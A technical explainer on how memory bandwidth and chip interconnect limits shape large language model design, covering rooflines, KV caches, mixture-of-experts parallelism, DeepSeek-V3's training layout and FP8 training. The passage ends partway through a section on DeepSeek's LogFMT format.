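# How memory and interconnect limits shape model architecture and training methods

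## Why moving data, not arithmetic, often sets the pace

Companies train and run large language models on accelerators, chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do many multiplications and additions at once. An accelerator keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the chip, and exchanges data with other accelerators over links and networks. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory and typically sends only about 50 billion bytes a second to chips in other servers. When a computation needs data faster than the memory or connections can deliver it, the arithmetic units sit idle, and adding more of them would not help.

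Model developers choose attention designs, expert counts, number formats and training schedules partly to reduce the amount of data stored or moved. Chinese developers have had particular reason to do this, because US export rules left them with Nvidia chips that have slower links (the H800) or much less computing power (the H20), and with Huawei's Ascend chips.

### What a transformer stores and moves

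A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-3-70B has 70 billion of them, which fill 140 GB in BF16, a 16-bit (two-byte) format. Activations are the intermediate results for the tokens being processed. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of one set of activations as B × T × d × s bytes, for B sequences of T tokens, with d numbers per token and s bytes per number. One sequence of 4,096 tokens at DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 takes up 59 MB in BF16. Every layer produces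 several such sets.

Training needs more memory than running the finished model. It has to keep many activations until the backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and calculates how each weight should change. The results, called gradients, take one number per weight. The optimizer, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights, also stores running averages of past gradients, called optimizer states. There are usually two of these per weight, often stored at higher precision than the weights.

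A model that is answering a user needs no gradients, but it builds up a KV cache. Attention computes a key and a value vector for each token, and every later token needs them again. Storing them saves the work of recalculating them, at the price of memory that grows with the length of the text. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the size for one sequence as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

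where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side. For Llama-3-70B (80 layers, 8 key-value heads, dimension 128) this gives about 328 KB per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. The weights alone already exceed the 80 GB of one H100.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations that a computation performs per byte moved. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which calculating and reading take equally long. For the H100 that is 989 trillion over 3.35 trillion, or about 295 operations per byte. The roofline is the speed limit that follows, and ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), from a US course on supercomputing, states it as

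attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

An H100 running a computation with an intensity of 30 can therefore reach about a tenth of its peak. The formula assumes overlap, meaning that the chip reads data and calculates at the same time. Without overlap the two times add up, but as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* points out, their sum is at most twice the larger one, so the estimate is off by at most a factor of two.

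Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying the vectors of B tokens by a D × F weight matrix takes 2BDF operations. In BF16 the matrix occupies 2DF bytes, and other memory traffic is negligible while B is small compared with D and F, so the arithmetic intensity is about B operations per byte. An H100 needs to process roughly 300 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. Below that number, it takes about as long to process one token as a hundred, because the chip has to read the same matrix either way.

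The usual measure of system performance is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work for the model. It never reaches 100%. How To Scale Your Model reports that an H100 can usually achieve only 80–85% of its claimed peak, even when memory is not the limit. The textbook also applies the roofline to links between chips, replacing bytes read with bytes sent and memory speed with link speed.

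### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a prompt in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. Decoding then produces the answer one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory.

The reason is the B in the calculation above. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, each weight is used for about 4,000 tokens, so the intensity is in the thousands, far above 295. Decoding for a single user processes one token per pass. A model with P parameters then performs about 2P operations (a multiplication and an addition for each weight) and reads 2P bytes of BF16 weights. That is 1 operation per byte, so MFU on an H100 cannot exceed about a third of one percent.

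Singh considers Llama-3-70B running on a B200, a later Nvidia GPU with enough memory to hold the model and a cache of 128,000 tokens. Each new token requires reading 182 GB, which takes 22.7 milliseconds at the B200's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, so the user gets at most 44 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take about 0.2 milliseconds at peak speed.

When a chip serves many users together, one reading of the weights serves the whole batch, so the number of operations per byte of weights read grows with the number of users. But each user has a separate KV cache, and the chip has to read all of them. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each stored key and value, so attention does about 8 operations per byte of cache at any batch size. Singh calculates that with 32 users the chip reads more cache than weights once each text passes 13,400 tokens, and with 256 users once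 each passes 1,700. For this reason, much of the work on attention since 2024 has aimed to shrink the cache.

Decoding is memory-bound for the Llama models behind those calculations, but Singh's conclusion that this holds everywhere that matters is too strong. StepFun, a Chinese developer, reports in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) that DeepSeek's compressed attention does about 512 operations per byte of an 8-bit cache. That exceeds the ratio of compute to memory bandwidth on an H20, an A800 or an Ascend 910B, so arithmetic becomes the limit on those chips.

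### Mixture of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture of experts (MoE) splits the feed-forward part of a layer into many smaller networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. A small router scores all the experts for each token and picks the k highest-scoring ones. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' results, weighted by their scores.

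DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each MoE layer and picks 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's training compute at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1-405B, a dense model with fewer parameters.

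Mixture-of-experts models save only arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) stresses that all the experts have to stay in memory, along with their gradients and optimizer states during training. Each expert also processes only a small fraction of the tokens, so the model needs a larger batch to keep the hardware busy. According to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, the batch needed for high MFU is the dense model's batch divided by S, the fraction of experts that each token uses. With 8 experts out of 256, S is 1/32, and the roughly 300 tokens that keep an H100 busy on a dense model become more than 9,000. A batch that large usually requires many chips working together, so the links between them also matter.

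### Four ways to split a model

Data parallelism gives each chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The chips must combine their gradients once per training step, which for a 70-billion-parameter model in BF16 means 140 GB of gradients. However, a step at this scale often covers millions of tokens, and much of the exchange can overlap with the backward pass. Full copies also waste memory. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes a variant, fully sharded data parallelism, that spreads weights, gradients and optimizer states over all the chips. Each chip gathers the weights it needs shortly before using them.

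Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different chips. In the forward pass, each group sends only its final activations to the next, once per micro-batch (a slice of the batch), and gradients of the same size come back later. For the 4,096 tokens in the example above, this is 59 MB per boundary. This is the lightest traffic of the four, but chips at the end of the pipeline wait for the first micro-batch to arrive, and those at the start run out of work early.

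Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip holds a partial result for every token, and the chips must add these results together before continuing, normally once after attention and once after the feed-forward part. A full set of activations therefore crosses the links twice per layer in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and the chips have little other work to do in the meantime, so developers generally keep tensor parallelism within one server.

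Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. Before the experts can start, each chip dispatches its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and afterwards the results come back and the chip combines them. Both are all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip sends different data to every other. NVIDIA's engineers give the amount that each chip sends in one exchange as

T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP

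numbers, for T tokens on the chip, K experts per token, a vector width of h, and experts spread over EP chips. With 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's 8 experts and 64 chips, that is about 460 MB in BF16, eight times the traffic at a pipeline boundary. It happens twice in every MoE layer, or 116 times in one forward pass of DeepSeek-V3.

Tensor parallelism could also split the experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that expert parallelism sends no more data than tensor parallelism, as long as the chips are few compared with the active experts. Expert parallelism also keeps each expert's matrices whole, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* warns that splitting these already small matrices makes the arithmetic less efficient. Large training runs usually combine several of the four methods, and the choice depends on which links are fast.

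### The chips

The table lists the accelerators that matter most for the cases in this report. Arithmetic speed is given for 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second (TFLOP/s). The in-node link connects chips within one server or rack, and the between-node network connects servers.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Operations per byte of memory | In-node link, both directions added (GB/s) | Between-node network per chip, one direction (GB/s) |
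|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 900 | 50 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 400 | 50 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 | 900 | 50 |
| A800 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 156 | 400 | 25 |
| Ascend 910B | 280–320 | 64 | 1.6 | 175–200 | 392 | 25 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2,500 | 192 | 8.0 | 312 | 1,800 | 50 |

Published figures for these chips are easy to misread. NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, but that rate applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros, and ordinary matrices get half of it. Makers also tend to add both directions together when they quote the bandwidth of links within a node, so the H100's 900 GB/s NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way, and the H800's 400 GB/s link carries 200 GB/s each way. Network cards are rated by their speed in one direction, so a card rated at 400 gigabits a second sends 50 GB/s.

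The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its halved NVLink bandwidth, though it also lost most of its 64-bit arithmetic, which language models do not use. The A800 likewise has slower NVLink than the older A100, which ran at 600 GB/s, and Lenovo Press calls this the only difference. In the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic throughput instead. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 148 TFLOP/s, with memory and links as good as the H100's or better. The H20's balance point is only 37 operations per byte, which makes it poor for training but rather good for decoding.

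The entries for Huawei's 910B are less certain than others. Huawei has sold several versions of the chip. The lower arithmetic figure comes from StepFun and is for the weakest version that it knew of. The higher one comes from arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), which also gives the total link bandwidth of 392 GB/s. That total is listed alongside Nvidia's two-way figures, so it most likely counts both directions as well. The connection between any two 910B chips runs at only 56 GB/s.

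The GB200 row's arithmetic figure comes from *gpu network constants*, and its memory figure is Singh's for the B200, a GPU of the same generation. The GB200's in-node link connects 72 GPUs in one rack, while the other Nvidia chips in the table usually come in servers of eight.

The network column describes typical servers because buyers choose network cards separately from the chips. For the H20, A800 and 910B, the values are the ones StepFun assumed in its comparison.

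### Three ratios for the H800

The roofline can now be worked out for each channel of an H800 running in BF16. To keep 989 TFLOP/s busy, the chip needs:

- about 295 operations for every byte it reads from memory, at 3.35 TB/s;
- about 4,900 operations for every byte it sends over NVLink, at 200 GB/s one way;
- about 19,800 operations for every byte it sends over InfiniBand, the between-node network, at 50 GB/s.

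Zhao and colleagues measured about 160 GB/s on NVLink and assume an effective 40 GB/s on InfiniBand, which raises the last two requirements to about 6,200 and 24,700.

Tensor parallelism shows how much the H800's slower NVLink matters. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two chips split a matrix multiplication along the dimension D over which they sum, then exchange partial results. They perform D/2 operations per byte sent, or about 3,600 for D = 7,168. An H100, with 450 GB/s each way, needs only 2,200 operations per byte to stay busy. An H800 needs 4,900, so it has to wait for the link.

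For expert parallelism, the InfiniBand ratio matters most. In a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3, again with 4,096 tokens per chip and with the experts spread over 64 chips, each chip sends about 54 GB over the 116 exchanges of a forward pass. That would take 1.1 seconds if all of it went over InfiniBand at full speed. The arithmetic for those tokens, at two operations for each of 37 billion active parameters, takes 0.3 seconds at peak speed. The real gap is a little smaller because some tokens go to experts in the same server and travel over NVLink. The estimate roughly agrees with the findings of NVIDIA's engineers that unoptimised exchanges can take up to 60% of total training time in models of this kind. A developer can close the gap by sending fewer copies of each token, using fewer bits per number, or running the exchange while the chip does other arithmetic, and DeepSeek did all three.

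## DeepSeek-V3: training on 2,048 chips with slowed links

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, in 256 servers (nodes) of eight each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the run, and Zhao and colleagues later explained which design choices followed from the hardware.

### The parallel layout

DeepSeek divided the model's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages of about four layers, with 128 chips working on each stage. Every layer except the first three contains 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight nodes, four experts to a chip. The 128 chips of a stage hold two copies of the stage's experts. For everything else in the stage, including attention, each chip has a full copy of the weights and works on its own part of the batch. Chips with the same weights divide the optimizer states among themselves, a form of sharded data parallelism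 called ZeRO-1, since only the weight update at the end of a step uses these states. For most of the run, one step covered 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens.

The layout has no tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues ruled out for training because the H800's NVLink is too slow. For example, attention in a single layer takes about 2.2 trillion operations for 4,096 tokens, which eight chips could share and finish in 0.28 milliseconds at peak BF16 speed. To add up their partial results by the usual method, each chip would then send about 103 MB, or 1.75 times the 59 MB set of activations. That would take 0.23 milliseconds over an H100's NVLink but 0.51 over an H800's, nearly twice as long as the arithmetic.

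Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold whole attention matrices and all the activations for its tokens, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, including recomputation. When serving the model, DeepSeek does use tensor parallelism for attention, across four chips, because splitting the work shortens the wait for an answer.

### Limiting each token to four nodes

Most of the remaining traffic comes from expert parallelism. DeepSeek reports a computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1, so chips that alternated between the two would spend about half their time waiting.

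DeepSeek cut InfiniBand traffic by restricting the router to choose experts on at most four nodes for each token. If sending one copy of a token over InfiniBand takes time t, reaching eight experts on eight different nodes takes 8t. When several of the experts share a node, that node needs only one copy, because the receiving chip can pass it on over NVLink. Reaching experts on M nodes therefore takes Mt, so the cap lowers the maximum from 8t to 4t.

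To apply the cap, DeepSeek split each layer's experts into eight groups of 32, one per node. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores on every node and keeps the four nodes with the largest sums. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts from the 128 on those nodes. The token's chip sends one copy to each chosen node, to the chip in the same position there (the third chip sends to the third chip). That chip forwards the token over NVLink to the chips that hold the experts. On the way back, each node sums its experts' results before sending them, so it sends only one vector per token over InfiniBand.

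The cap accounts for only part of the drop from 8t to 4t. If the router picked each token's eight experts at random from the 256, they would be on 5.3 nodes on average. Forwarding over NVLink alone would then cut the traffic by a third, and the cap would cut the remainder by a quarter. The cap also limits every token to at most 4t.

DeepSeek also dispatches tokens in FP8, which halves the bytes sent in that direction. In the example at the end of the previous section, the cap and FP8 dispatch together reduce each chip's InfiniBand traffic from 54 GB to about 20 GB, and the transfer time from 1.1 seconds to 0.4. The arithmetic takes 0.3 seconds at peak speed and longer in practice, so the estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1.

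DeepSeek claims that V3 could use up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. NVLink carries 160 GB/s in practice and InfiniBand carries 50 GB/s, a ratio of 3.2. In the time one copy of a token takes to arrive over InfiniBand, NVLink can deliver 3.2 copies inside the node. Four nodes with 3.2 experts each make 12.8, which DeepSeek rounds up to 13. The claim covers only communication, and using 13 experts instead of eight would still require about 60% more expert arithmetic.

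The same calculation shows that V3, which averages two experts per node, leaves more than a third of the NVLink capacity unused during these exchanges. InfiniBand was the bottleneck for expert parallelism, and DeepSeek's InfiniBand cards were as fast as those in a typical H100 cluster, so a developer with H100s would have had much the same problem. The slower NVLink hurt DeepSeek mainly by ruling out tensor parallelism.

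Restricting the router might make the model worse, because the eight best experts for a token are sometimes spread over more than four nodes. Zhao and colleagues say they tested the restriction on small models before the full run, but they give an accuracy figure only for FP8 in their description of these tests.

Uneven load would also slow the exchange, since every chip has to wait for the one with the most tokens. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty harms the model. DeepSeek mainly balanced the load by adding a bias to each expert's score. After every step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their results get.

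### Hiding communication with DualPipe

A chip cannot easily overlap a micro-batch's token exchange with computation for the same micro-batch, because the experts cannot start until the tokens arrive. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, therefore runs two micro-batches together on each chip, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass. It splits the work of each into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. While one micro-batch's tokens are in transit, the chip computes for the other.

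The backward pass computes gradients for a stage's inputs, which the preceding stage needs immediately, and gradients for the weights, which can wait. DualPipe separates the two computations and fills idle time in the schedule by computing weight gradients.

DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends at once. The chips at one end run the first stage for half the micro-batches and the last stage for the other half. This shortens the bubbles, the idle periods while the pipeline fills and drains. But each chip has to hold the weights of two stages, so the system keeps two copies of the model.

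DeepSeek compares DualPipe with two other schedules. In 1F1B, each stage alternates between one forward and one backward pass. ZB1P does the same but delays the weight gradients to fill idle time. In the table, PP is the number of pipeline stages. F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B is the time for a full backward pass, and W is the part of B spent on weight gradients. F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. Activation memory is given in multiples of the amount one micro-batch uses in one stage.

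| Schedule | Bubble | Copies of parameters | Peak activation memory | Example: no communication | Example: heavy communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 1 | PP | 45 | 75 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 1 | PP | 15 | 45 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 2 | PP + 1 | 14 | 21 |

The last two columns apply the formulas to 16 stages. In both, arithmetic takes one unit of time in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one of those two for weight gradients. In the final column, communication adds one unit to each pass unless the schedule hides it. DualPipe hides all of it when the two passes overlap, and its bubble is then less than half of ZB1P's. DeepSeek says DualPipe is also more efficient when communication is light, but in this example its advantage over ZB1P nearly disappears without the added communication time. In the actual run, bubbles took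 up about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, according to Zhao and colleagues.

DeepSeek considers the extra memory for the second copy of the parameters small, because 64-way expert parallelism leaves few experts on each chip. By a rough count, each chip holds 1.7 billion parameters per copy. With two bytes for each weight and four for its gradient, the second copy needs about 10 GB of the chip's 80 GB. DeepSeek may not have needed the second copy. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work found that feeding the pipeline from both ends is unnecessary and can be removed with a "cut-in-half" procedure.

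### Processors reserved for communication

An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which normally do the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek assigned 20 of them to communication during training because the hardware does not pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink on its own. These SMs copied tokens into and out of the network buffers, forwarded them from one network to the other, added up expert results and converted number formats.

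DeepSeek wrote its own kernels (programs that run on the GPU) for this and divided the 20 SMs into 10 channels. During dispatch, separate groups of threads send over InfiniBand, forward to NVLink and receive from NVLink. During combine, they reverse these steps. The kernels move threads between these tasks as the load changes. DeepSeek also used custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language, and tuned the size of the data chunks so that communication would take less of the cache that the other SMs need.

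Reserving 20 SMs for communication takes up 15% of the chip, but it still saves time when the ratio of computation to communication is 1:1. If arithmetic and communication each take one unit of time, doing them in turn takes two. With the remaining 112 SMs, the arithmetic takes 1.18 units, and if all the communication happens during that time, the whole job also takes 1.18 units, which is 1.7 times as fast.

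DeepSeek published its communication kernels as an open-source library, DeepEP. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on 16 to 128 GPUs, it moved more than 40 GB/s per GPU over network cards that can carry at most 50 GB/s. For serving, DeepSeek uses the network cards to send tokens directly to their destinations, so all the SMs are free to run the model.

DeepSeek asked chip makers for a separate processor to handle communication in training. Better software has since reduced the need for one. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* reports that the company's library can use NVLink's full bandwidth with eight SMs on H100-generation chips. On clusters linked by InfiniBand, about four SMs are enough to approach the network cards' maximum speed.

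### The eight-plane network

The InfiniBand network is a fat tree, in which an upper layer of switches connects the lower switches that the chips plug into. With 64-port switches, two layers can connect 2,048 chips. A third layer raises the maximum to 65,536 but adds delay, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that it raises the cost per chip from about $4,390 to $7,500.

DeepSeek designed its network to grow without a third layer of switches. It built eight separate two-layer networks, called planes, and connected the first chip of every node to the first plane, the second chip to the second plane, and so on. Together the planes can connect up to 16,384 chips at the cost of a two-layer network. Data going to a chip in a different position must travel partly over NVLink, as it already does under DeepSeek's routing.

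Zhao and colleagues trained V3 on the same 2,048 chips with the eight-plane network and with a single-plane one. Training speed was the same within measurement error, at 272.8 billion tokens a day with eight planes and 272.5 billion with one. The eight planes keep congestion in one plane from spreading to the others, and they would have made a larger cluster cheaper. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held DeepSeek's deployment to just over two thousand GPUs, a size at which an ordinary two-layer network costs the same per chip.

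### What the run cost

DeepSeek reports that the final run took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours:

| Phase | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took less than two months. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the total is GPU-hours multiplied by a price, it also leaves out salaries. It is the cost of repeating the final run once every design decision has been made, and is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to develop V3.

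The low figure also comes more from the model's sparse design than from the communication work. V3 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama-3.1-405B, whereas hiding communication saved at most a factor of two. The two are connected, though, because the sparse design creates the all-to-all traffic.

### LongCat-Flash: changing the model to make room for overlap

DualPipe changes the order in which chips do their work, but not what the model computes. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, changed the model itself in *LongCat-Flash*, which has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion per token (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025).

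In a model like V3, the shared expert is the only expert that can work on a token while it travels, because every chip has its own copy. The shared expert finishes before the exchange does. Meituan's LongCat-Flash instead has the tokens' home chip run a dense feed-forward network on them while they travel to the experts and back. Each layer contains two attention blocks, dense feed-forward networks and a group of experts, and a shortcut sends the first attention block's output directly to the experts. Meituan also splits the tokens into two chunks, so that one chunk's exchange can overlap with the other's expert computation.

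The shortcut gives the experts input from an earlier point in the layer, which could have made the model worse. To check, Meituan trained pairs of smaller models with and without the shortcut, using three types of attention, and found nearly identical loss curves. This is good evidence that the shortcut does little harm, but Meituan compared only training loss, and the largest test model had 193 billion parameters, about a third as many as LongCat-Flash.

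Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on tens of thousands of accelerators it does not name, with network connections of 200 gigabits a second per chip, half the speed of DeepSeek's. Like DeepSeek, it avoided tensor parallelism. It split each sequence across eight chips for attention (context parallelism) and spread the experts over groups of 32 chips. Meituan mostly sent every chip in a group all of the group's tokens, so traffic does not grow with the number of experts each token uses. An ordinary all-to-all would have sent a separate copy of each token for every expert it uses.

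With the shortcut, the share of training time that chips spent only on dispatch and combine fell from 25.3% to 8.4%. If nothing else changed, each step took about 18% less time. Some communication still did not overlap with computation, whereas DeepSeek reports nearly complete overlap for V3. The shortcut also helps during inference, because LongCat-Flash can overlap the two within a single batch, while DeepSeek's method needs two micro-batches in progress at once. Meituan calculates that this nearly halves the theoretical minimum time per output token compared with models such as V3.

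### What later models kept and dropped

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, also used H800s for Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at the company, writes that Moonshot tried many alternatives to V3's architecture and none did better. It therefore kept the architecture but raised the expert count from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads to 64, and removed the limit on routing.

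Liu explains the removal mainly in terms of serving. Expert groups help balance the load when a chip holds several experts. Moonshot expected to spread the model so widely that each chip would hold at most one, and it found that making extra copies of busy experts worked better. Liu also says that a freer router improves the model because it can choose from more combinations of experts, but gives no figures.

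The training layout suggests another reason. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it used 16-way pipeline parallelism, as DeepSeek did, but only 16-way expert parallelism. Sixteen chips fill two nodes, so a token never has to reach more than one other node, and a limit of four nodes would have had no effect. The smaller groups also mean that each chip holds 24 experts per layer, compared with four in V3. Moonshot chose them because halving the attention heads had left less computation to overlap with communication between chips.

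With so many experts on each chip, Moonshot did not have enough memory for DualPipe. K2's weights and gradients fill about 6 TB across 256 chips, or roughly 24 GB per chip, and the second copy that DualPipe needs would have brought this to 48 GB. Moonshot instead used an interleaved form of 1F1B, in which each chip holds several separate slices of the model. By starting with more micro-batches in progress, it could still overlap the expert exchange with arithmetic. The extra slices require more transfers between pipeline stages, but Moonshot ran most of these while the chips calculated weight gradients. It kept the same layout for its next model, according to *Kimi K2.5*.

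*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has also removed the routing limit on the number of nodes and redesigned the parallel layout to keep training efficient. V4 still has many small experts plus shared ones, and it still overlaps communication with computation, but at a finer grain. A single kernel now splits a layer's experts into small groups, called waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of finished waves. DeepSeek found that communication within an MoE layer of V4 takes less time than computation, so a chip can hide all of it without a second micro-batch. In inference tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the kernel ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that keep communication and computation in separate kernels.

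## Sending and storing fewer bits: FP8, FP4 and a format that was abandoned

Overlapping communication with computation hides the time that communication takes, but the chips still send the same number of bytes. Using fewer bits per number reduces the bytes sent over the links and stored in memory. It can also speed up arithmetic. An H800's peak throughput in FP8, for example, is twice its peak in BF16. But using fewer bits also increases rounding error, which can make the model worse or cause the training run to fail.

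### How a number fits into eight bits

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds the remaining digits. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. E4M3, the kind of FP8 that DeepSeek uses, has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Three mantissa bits allow only eight steps between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%. E4M3 also has a narrow range, with a smallest positive value of about 0.002 and a largest value of 448.

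To fit numbers into this range, software multiplies each group by a single scale factor that makes the group's largest number 448, and undoes the scaling later. This works badly when a group contains an outlier, and language models regularly produce a few activations far larger than the rest. The outlier sets the scale, which pushes the other numbers towards the bottom of the range, where E4M3 has few values. Numbers below about 1/29,000 of the outlier lose precision, and those below about 1/460,000 become zero.

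### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 training

DeepSeek limited the effect of outliers by using many scales. Each token's activations get a separate scale for every 128 numbers (a 1×128 tile), so a token at V3's width of 7,168 has 56 scales. Weights get one scale per 128×128 block. An outlier then affects only its own tile or block. The small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 for gradients, whereas earlier FP8 systems used E5M2, which has a wider range but only two mantissa bits.

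Adding up the products caused a separate problem. A matrix multiplication sums thousands of products, but the H800's tensor cores (its matrix-multiplication units) keep only about 14 bits of the running total when the inputs are FP8, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moves the partial sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products and adds it to a 32-bit (FP32) total in the chip's general-purpose units. The same units apply the scales, which also change every 128 numbers. While one group of threads does this, another can keep the tensor cores busy. Zhao and colleagues still consider the extra data movement a significant overhead, and asked for tensor cores that apply the scales themselves, a feature Nvidia included in its next generation of chips, Blackwell.

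DeepSeek used FP8 for most matrix multiplications but kept attention, the routers, normalisation, the embeddings and the output layer at higher precision. It used FP32 for the gradients and the weights that the optimizer updates, and BF16 for the optimizer states. It saved most activations for the backward pass in FP8, which reduced memory use.

Before the full V3 run, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller MoE models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion trained on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss (the prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. This is good evidence for FP8 at that scale, but DeepSeek compared only loss and did not repeat V3's much longer run in BF16.

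The choice of which values share a scale can affect whether training is stable. When DeepSeek scaled activation gradients in 128×128 blocks, as it does weights, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek attributes this to using one scale for a block of 128 tokens, because these gradients differ greatly in size from token to token.

### Three bytes instead of four

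V3 sends tokens to experts in FP8 but returns their results in BF16. The round trip to each expert takes 3 bytes per dimension, instead of the 4 it would take with BF16 both ways. At V3's width, that is 21.5 KB instead of 28.7 KB, a saving of only a quarter. In the backward pass, gradients also go out in FP8 and come back in BF16.

DeepSeek says only that combine needs the higher precision, but the reason is fairly clear from the design. The experts' first multiplication uses FP8 inputs anyway, so rounding a token before dispatch rather than after adds no error. But the experts' results go into a weighted sum, which is added to the vector that all later layers build on. V3 keeps that vector in BF16, and rounding the results to FP8 would introduce a new error in every layer.

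In 2025 Zhao and colleagues were testing FP8, a 12-bit format and a mixture of FP8 and BF16 for combine. *DeepSeek-V4* still lists FP8 for dispatch and BF16 for combine, which together take 3 bytes per dimension. At that size, each GB/s of link speed can keep pace with 6.1 TFLOP/s of expert arithmetic in V4-Pro, the larger V4 model. Using BF16 in both directions would reduce this to 4.6 TFLOP/s.

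Newer evidence suggests that combine could use fewer bits. *Communicate the Change* (2026) reports tests on 19 modified versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Using FP8 for all expert traffic, including combine, changed overall task performance by at most 0.29 percentage points. But adapting an existing model is an easier test than training one from scratch on trillions of tokens, so DeepSeek's caution may still be justified.

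Converting numbers between formats also takes time. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports this effect when serving DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with the experts spread over 128 processors. Dispatch carried half as much data as combine, but the conversion made it slightly slower for small batches, and it was faster only above 32 tokens per processor. In training, repeated conversions between FP8 and BF16 also add memory traffic. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) describes a system that keeps data in FP8 between operations. It reached up to 21% higher throughput and used 16.5 GB less peak memory per GPU than BF16 training and simpler FP8 systems, and it converged about as well as BF16 training.

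### LogFMT, the format DeepSeek did not use

DeepSeek also designed its own format for combine, called LogFMT. It spaces the available values evenly on a logarithmic scale between the smallest and largest numbers in a tile.

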